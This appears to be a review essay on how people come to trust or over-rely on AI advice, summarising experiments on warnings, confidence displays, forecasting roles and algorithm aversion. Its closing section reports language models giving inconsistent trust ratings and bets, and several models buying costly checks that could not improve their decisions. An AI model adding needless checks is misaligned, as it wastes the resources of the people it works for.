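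The same people also estimated the number of beans in a jar, and no intervention significantly improved the ratio on this task. With the unstated answer, which left out the last step of the calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Many seem to have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

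Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which colour-coded uncertainty reduced overreliance on AI search answers, but their own results show why that reduction isn't enough to recommend colour-coding. The colours may also be hard to interpret. They mark words to which the model assigned a low probability, which can happen just because several other words would have fitted equally well. Participants learned that red meant "uncertain", but not how the system calculated uncertainty. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

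### Systems that respond to the user's trust

A fixed warning is the same for credulous and suspicious users. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a system that changes its behaviour according to how much the user trusts it. Graduates answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with help from a simulated AI that was right on about two-thirds of the problems. Each participant did 30 problems, and after each one they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each science group had 30 people and each group of doctors had 20.

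Trust affected how well doctors used the AI's advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive system showed reasons for its answer when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. These counterarguments reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23%. The sum of the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers refused fell by 19–36%, so the counterarguments reduced these errors overall rather than replacing one kind with the other. Final accuracy in these high-trust cases rose by 8–20%.

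When users' trust was low, showing them reasons that supported the AI's answer made them reject right answers 13–31% less often. It also reduced the combined total of rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones by 9–38%. Giving reasons every time worked less well, and always giving supporting reasons lowered the doctors' accuracy, perhaps because it made too many wrong diagnoses sound plausible.

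These results are more encouraging than those for fixed warnings, probably because a counterargument gives people something to check against what they know. But they are less certain than the percentages suggest, because the groups were small and the comparisons cover only the moments when trust was high or low. Since the interventions could affect later trust, the people who reached those moments may have differed between groups. Participants shown supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, and the wait itself may have helped. In a separate test, a forced 10-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance when trust was high, even without a counterargument. A message that "the AI is thinking", shown for 10 seconds before the advice, did not help people whose trust was low.

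Such a system would also be hard to use outside the laboratory, because it requires a measure of the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people interacted with the AI, but couldn't do so accurately enough. Even an accurate trust rating wouldn't show whether the trust was misplaced, so a system that was right 99% of the time would still present arguments against its own answers.

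### Messages about risk in general

A company could instead explain the risks before people use its chatbot. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 American adults and health questions. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Some cards covered risks of language models in general, and others covered risks specific to health. Some participants also read how the models work and why this leads to errors. Everyone then viewed the same five scripted conversations, on topics such as diabetes and loneliness.

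Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the comparison group and 2.73 among people who read the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the models work made no significant difference. The cards also reduced people's preference for a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but not when they wanted company.

Readers of the cards were about as confident about when to use a chatbot as the comparison group (3.85 versus 3.97 out of 5), although the researchers had expected the cards to increase that confidence. Many readers wrote that they should be careful or verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

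People's decisions may have changed even though their confidence stayed flat, since someone can choose better without feeling surer. But the experiment never asked participants to accept or reject an answer known to be right or wrong, so it can't show how much correct advice the cards would lead people to refuse, or whether the loss of trust would prevent any mistakes.

The cards affected trust most among people who scored lowest on a two-question test of how language models work. In the comparison group, these people trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. This would be an improvement if the better-informed participants' trust better matched the chatbots' accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues didn't measure.

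## Operators compared with people who made their own forecast

People's role in a decision, like feedback and warnings, can change how much they trust an AI system. Operators have to act on a forecast made by someone or something else. Other people make their own forecast before they see the AI system's, and must then decide how much to adjust theirs toward it.

Suppose an AI system forecasts that electricity demand will peak at 42 gigawatts (GW) tomorrow. A grid operator uses this forecast to decide how many power stations to keep on standby. An operator who overtrusts the AI keeps too few stations ready. An analyst at the same company had already forecast 45 GW before seeing the AI's forecast. The analyst may revise the 45 GW forecast too far toward 42 GW if they overtrust the AI, but they can also err by revising it too little.

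A second forecast ought to be an advantage. Suppose the analyst's typical error is twice the AI's, as in the used-car example, so that the best weight for the AI's forecast is again 80%. If the errors are 2 GW and 1 GW and the analyst moves a share w of the way towards the AI's forecast, the typical error of the result is

√(w² × 1² + (1 − w)² × 2²) GW

| Share of the way moved | Final forecast | Typical error |
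|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0 GW | 2.00 GW |
| 50% | 43.5 GW | 1.12 GW |
| 60% | 43.2 GW | 1.00 GW |
| 80% | 42.6 GW | 0.89 GW |
| 100% | 42.0 GW | 1.00 GW |

An analyst who gives the AI's forecast a weight between 60% and 100%, and their own forecast the rest, does better than the AI alone. But an analyst who weights the two equally forecasts worse than the operator, who knows less and uses the AI's forecast as it is.

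The two jobs differ in other ways that could affect trust.

| | Grid operator | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | None | 45 GW, which may be awkward to abandon |
| Private evidence | Knows little about what went into the forecast | May know something the AI doesn't, such as that a steelworks is about to reopen |
| Credit and blame | Can say they followed the official forecast | Gets the credit if 45 GW is right, and looks foolish for dropping it |
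| Workload | Has the whole grid to watch | Has already done the work |
| Chance to check | May find out only when demand peaks | Can compare the two forecasts at once |

Most of these differences should make the operator rely on the AI more than the analyst does, but they could also have the opposite effect. An operator who expects to be blamed for a blackout may keep extra stations running no matter how confident the AI is. An analyst who was never sure about 45 GW may be glad to share the responsibility with the AI.

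### Choosing between an algorithm and a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose whether a statistical model's future forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The tasks included predicting students' performance and the amount of air traffic in different places. Before choosing, participants saw how the model's earlier forecasts had turned out, how a human's had, both or neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

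In four of the five studies, the human forecaster was the participant. In the last, it was someone else, and seeing the model make mistakes still made people less willing to use it. So algorithm aversion can't come only from a wish to defend one's own forecasts. Unlike the analyst, the participants who bet on themselves had not yet made the forecasts they were betting on, so they had no particular number to defend.

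In one experiment in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), some participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, while others chose between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's. Most people in both groups chose the algorithm, but the majority was larger when the alternative was another person's estimate. This is fairly direct evidence that people favour their own forecasts. Logg and colleagues' participants may have preferred the algorithm overall, unlike many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, because they hadn't seen it make mistakes.

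Logg and colleagues also tested professionals who make forecasts in national security work. These professionals gave advice less weight than ordinary participants did, whether it came from an algorithm or people, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. A professional analyst might therefore underuse a good AI forecast even more than an amateur would.

### Seeing the prediction before or after forming a view

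*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2023) came closer to varying only position. Participants watched 20 clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants each decide whether to split or try to steal a prize that averaged more than £13,000. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal. An algorithm that used their faces, voices and words predicted their choices better (AUROC 0.71) than participants did (0.54).

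In the second experiment, the algorithm flagged four of the 20 clips, two as "very likely to steal" and two as "very likely to split". One group saw each flag before the clip, another saw it afterwards, and a control group saw no flags. Predictions this extreme were right 74% of the time, compared with 51–53% for participants judging alone. Following every flag would therefore have raised accuracy by about 22 points on the flagged clips, or more than four points across all 20.

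Without flags, participants gave only slightly different predictions for the two kinds of clip. Flags shown first made this difference more than five times as large and significantly improved accuracy. Flags shown afterwards had a significantly weaker effect on predictions and didn't significantly improve accuracy.

Both groups had the same information, and they rated the algorithm as equally accurate. But people who watched the clip first were more confident in their own ability and thought they were at least as accurate as the algorithm. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Someone who has just seen "very likely to steal" may notice a nervous smile, while someone who has decided the contestant is honest may explain the flag away. Seeing the flag early didn't seem to make people lazy,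 since both groups spent about the same time on each clip.

Early advice was better here because the algorithm was much more accurate than the participants. Early advice from an unreliable algorithm would presumably have done more harm. The participants who saw flags first weren't quite operators, because they still watched the clip and could form their own view. Every flag expressed high confidence, so the experiment can't show whether position changes how people respond to different levels of confidence.

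### Why people hold on to their own forecasts

In many experiments, people underweight advice, moving less far towards it than its accuracy warrants. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own view but not for the adviser's. The analyst can remember the weather report and sales figures behind their own forecast of 45 GW, but doesn't know the reasons for the AI's forecast of 42 GW.

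But people who have made their own forecast don't always give advice too little weight. In a study by Hanaki and colleagues, students predicted share prices, then moved their predictions about 80% of the way towards an algorithm's forecasts, but this barely improved their accuracy.

People are less likely to give up an answer when they are confident in it. In the puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants rated their confidence in their first answer from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was 1 and 35.9% if it was 5.

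The participants may often have been right to resist, because the paper's percentages imply that the AI was right in only 108 of the 206 disagreements. But the paper doesn't report how often participants' confident answers were correct. The figures are also imprecise, because they come from 27 master's students and an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. The experiment didn't assign people their level of confidence either, so the puzzles that left people most confident may have differed from the others.

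People can also prefer to bet on their own forecast for reasons other than its chance of winning. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) had people choose between betting on their own judgement and betting on a lottery they thought equally likely to pay. People tended to bet on their judgement in subjects they felt they knew well, and to take the lottery in subjects they didn't. Heath and Tversky suggest that this competence effect comes from credit and blame. An expert can take credit for winning such a bet, while someone who knows nothing about the subject is merely lucky if they win and looks foolish if they lose.

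This makes the analyst's bets hard to interpret. Suppose the analyst thinks their own 45 GW forecast has a 70% chance of being close enough to earn a $1,000 bonus, and the AI's forecast has a 75% chance. Tying the bonus to their own forecast costs them $50 on average. If they do it because they prefer to bet on their own skill, an observer might wrongly conclude that they think the AI is less accurate.

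Operators have no forecast of their own to favour, but the competence effect could still affect their bets. Those who feel ignorant about forecasting might avoid betting on the AI, and their matching probabilities would then understate how much they trust it.

### Operators who see the system's confidence

Engineers and psychologists tested confidence displays on operators long before chatbots. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, asked 41 students to search simulated radar images for enemy targets. Each image appeared for one second. A detection aid then stated 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that it contained a target, and the student decided. The confidence levels were calibrated, because targets were present in that percentage of the images given each rating.

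Students' answers followed the aid's confidence closely. With clear images, they reported a target 34% of the time when the aid's confidence was 25%, 52% at 50% and 77% at 75%. False alarms, or reports of a target when there was none, also increased with the aid's confidence. The false-alarm rate rose from 26% at the lowest confidence to 63% at the highest with clear images, and from 41% to 81% with poor images.

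Spain and Bliss compare these false alarms to automation bias, but the false alarms don't prove that users trusted the aid too much. Even a rational user who couldn't make out anything in the image would report a target every time the aid stated 75%.

The experiment also suggests that an aid's confidence influences operators about as much when they have better evidence of their own. Between the lowest and highest confidence, the false-alarm rate rose by 37 points when students saw clear images and by 40 points when they saw poor ones.

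The researchers described the aid to some students as an advanced expert system and to others as an obsolete one. The description mattered only when the images were poor. When the aid's confidence was 75%, students told it was advanced reported a target in 85% of the poor images, compared with 74% for students told it was obsolete, although both groups received the same advice.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) examined whether confidence information improves decisions overall. In each of 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with help from a recommendation system that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60% confidence. The two levels appeared equally often.

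When the system showed high confidence, the students decided faster, accepted more of its right advice and rejected less of its wrong advice. But they were no better at telling right advice from wrong, and overall they did no better than students who saw no confidence information. They relied on the system more in some missions and less in others, and the effects roughly cancelled out.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found a clearer benefit among pilots dealing with ice buildup in flight. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many of those who saw the current confidence rejected all low-confidence advice, including some that was right.

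That rule suited the pilots' system much better than it would have suited the students', because the pilots' system was right only 25% of the time at low confidence. The table shows the accuracy each rule would give if there were only two possible answers and the system were highly confident in half the cases.

| | Right at high confidence | Right at low confidence | Accuracy if the user follows everything | Accuracy if the user rejects low-confidence advice |
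|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' system | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Pilots' system | 89% | 25% | 57% | 82% |

An operator who has learned to reject low-confidence advice from one system could therefore do badly with another, because a "low" rating doesn't indicate whether the advice is still better than the alternative.

Workload may also explain some of the differences between studies. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites experiments in which graded alarms, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", led to better decisions than on-off alarms. Participants in those experiments had a second task at the same time, which left them less time to check each alarm, so they may have relied more on the system's confidence to decide which ones to look into. The students with the uncrewed vehicles had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to monitor. A real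 grid operator is probably busier than those students, so the quality of a confidence display might affect the operator's decisions more.

### Experience and self-confidence

*Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) tested how 37 trainee military pilots and 37 operational aircrew chose between an AI system and a person. In a simulated attack on a ground target close to friendly forces, a human controller and an AI-equipped drone each sent a different picture of the supposed target. Each source had a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and participants had five seconds to choose one.

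| Stated reliability | Trainees chose the human | Operational aircrew chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human's was higher | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI's was higher | 37% | 28% |

Both groups usually chose the source with the higher stated reliability, and operational aircrew did so significantly more often. When the two sources were equally reliable, both groups leaned towards the human, although the researchers had expected the experienced group to lean towards the AI. The difference between the groups here was not significant (p = 0.08), so it is weak evidence that experience strengthens the preference for the human.

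Choosing the human didn't reduce accuracy when the two were equally reliable, but it gave up 20 to 70 points when the AI's stated reliability was higher. Both groups chose the human in more than a quarter of those cases. They may have wanted a person to share responsibility for an attack, or doubted the drone's stated reliability. The operational aircrew were about 14 years older on average, so the experiment can't separate the effects of experience and age.

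According to a common theory, operators compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is higher. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this theory with 80 students who inspected simulated products for faults, first alone and then with an automated aid. The researchers set the difficulty so that people working alone should be right about 80% of the time. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half.

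Students with the better aid relied on it too little, although less so when they got feedback after each decision. Students with the worse aid also relied on it, even with feedback. Those who trusted an aid more relied on it more, as the theory predicts, but self-confidence had no effect. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the aid as a teammate and share the work with it, without deciding who should be responsible for what.

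Some reliance on the worse aid may have been sensible. A student could have followed it in close cases and used their own judgement for the rest. If the aid's errors were independent of the student's, the signal-detection model behind the experiment implies that this would raise accuracy from 80% to about 83%. With the better aid, the same approach would give about 92%.

Self-confidence was strongly related to reliance in the puzzle experiment but not in this one, possibly because the puzzle participants had committed to a specific answer and rated their confidence in it. The product inspectors rated their confidence in their decisions as a whole, and saw the aid's advice one second after each picture appeared. If this explanation is right, people defend a particular forecast rather than their general skill, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

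### How users judge forecasters

Operators may also help choose the system whose forecasts they use, and confident forecasts can make a system look better than it is. Yates, Price and colleagues (1996), in *Good Probabilistic Forecasters*, found that users' preferences among probability forecasters didn't match standard accuracy scores. Keren and Teigen (2001), in *Why Is p = .90 Better Than p = .70?*, found that people prefer forecasts close to certainty, even from a forecaster who is less well calibrated.

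This preference can be sensible. Suppose demand exceeds a critical level on half of all days. One system gives a 50% chance every day, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator distinguish high-demand days from the rest. A second system gives a 90% chance on some days and 10% on the others, and the outcome it rates as more likely occurs on 80% of days. It is overconfident by ten points but far more useful, with a Brier score of 0.17 compared with 0.25 (lower is better).

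The second system's advantage depends on how often it is on the right side. If it is on the right side on 70% of days, the two systems' Brier scores are equal. At 60%, its score is 0.33, worse than saying 50% every day. Its forecasts look equally decisive in all three cases, so an operator who hasn't seen how they turned out can't tell useful boldness from overconfidence. Operators who choose the bolder system anyway may encourage developers to build more like it.

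### What no experiment has compared directly

None of these experiments randomly assigned both a person's position and the AI's stated confidence and then measured trust with bets.

| Experiment | Did it vary the person's position? | Did it vary the system's stated confidence? | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Partly, between studies | No | Which forecaster to tie a bonus to |
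| Logg and colleagues | Yes, own or another person's estimate | No | Which estimate to use |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | Partly, flag before or after the clip | No | What a contestant would do |
| Spain and Bliss | No | Yes | Whether a target was present |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | No | Yes | Whether to accept the advice |
| Marchand and colleagues | No | Yes, as reliability | Which source to use |

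Overconfident AI may mislead operators more than people who have made their own forecast, but this is only an inference. Operators' decisions followed the system's stated confidence, and people who had already formed a view were harder for an algorithm to influence. But these results come from different tasks, and the experiments that varied people's position didn't vary the system's confidence.

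The inference could also be wrong. The analyst has to choose between two conflicting forecasts, and a stated confidence of 90% might decide the choice. In Li and colleagues' city-photograph experiment, participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, but the overconfident AI still led them to adopt more wrong answers than the calibrated one did.

A direct test would need three groups. Before seeing the AI's forecast of electricity demand, one group would make their own forecast and another would study the same data without making one. The third group would see only the AI's forecast. Within each group, the AI would state 70% confidence to some people and 90% to others for the same forecasts, and the researchers would measure each person's matching probability.

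Suppose the higher figure raised the average matching probability from 68% to 84% among people who saw only the AI's forecast, and from 62% to 70% among those who had made their own. Operators would then respond twice as strongly to the AI's confidence as people who had made a forecast. Results from the group that studied the data would help show whether seeing the evidence or making a forecast caused the difference. Since the competence effect could influence these bets, the researchers should also ask people directly how likely each forecast is to be right.

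### AI systems as operators

The operator may itself be an AI system, such as a language model that has to act on another program's forecast. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted the experiment of Dietvorst and colleagues to eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Asked to rate their trust from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, all eight models rated human experts higher than algorithms on average, by 5 to 31 points.

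The models' bets showed the opposite preference. For six of the tasks, each model saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the results, and had to bet $100 on one of the two forecasters. One forecaster was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better one half of the time, so a model that always bet on the better forecaster would have chosen the algorithm half of the time. The models chose it 69.9% of the time for predictions about students. Even for heart disease, where their preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%, and made no clear choice in the remaining cases.

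The gap between ratings and bets resembles the gap between people's questionnaire answers and their behaviour. But a language model has no money to lose, so a bet doesn't give it the same incentive to be accurate that it gives a person. The main results also date from mid-2024, and the models tested are now old.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven newer models in 324 scenarios with unreliable partners. In each scenario, a model decided three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The instructions gave the relevant probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

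Many of the other models' errors came from checking too much. In 32 scenarios where no check was worth its cost, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these scenarios, a check cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. More than half of the needless checks could not have improved the later decisions, whatever the result. Because the instructions described how reliable each partner was, the benchmark doesn't show how these models would respond to a partner that overstated its confidence.
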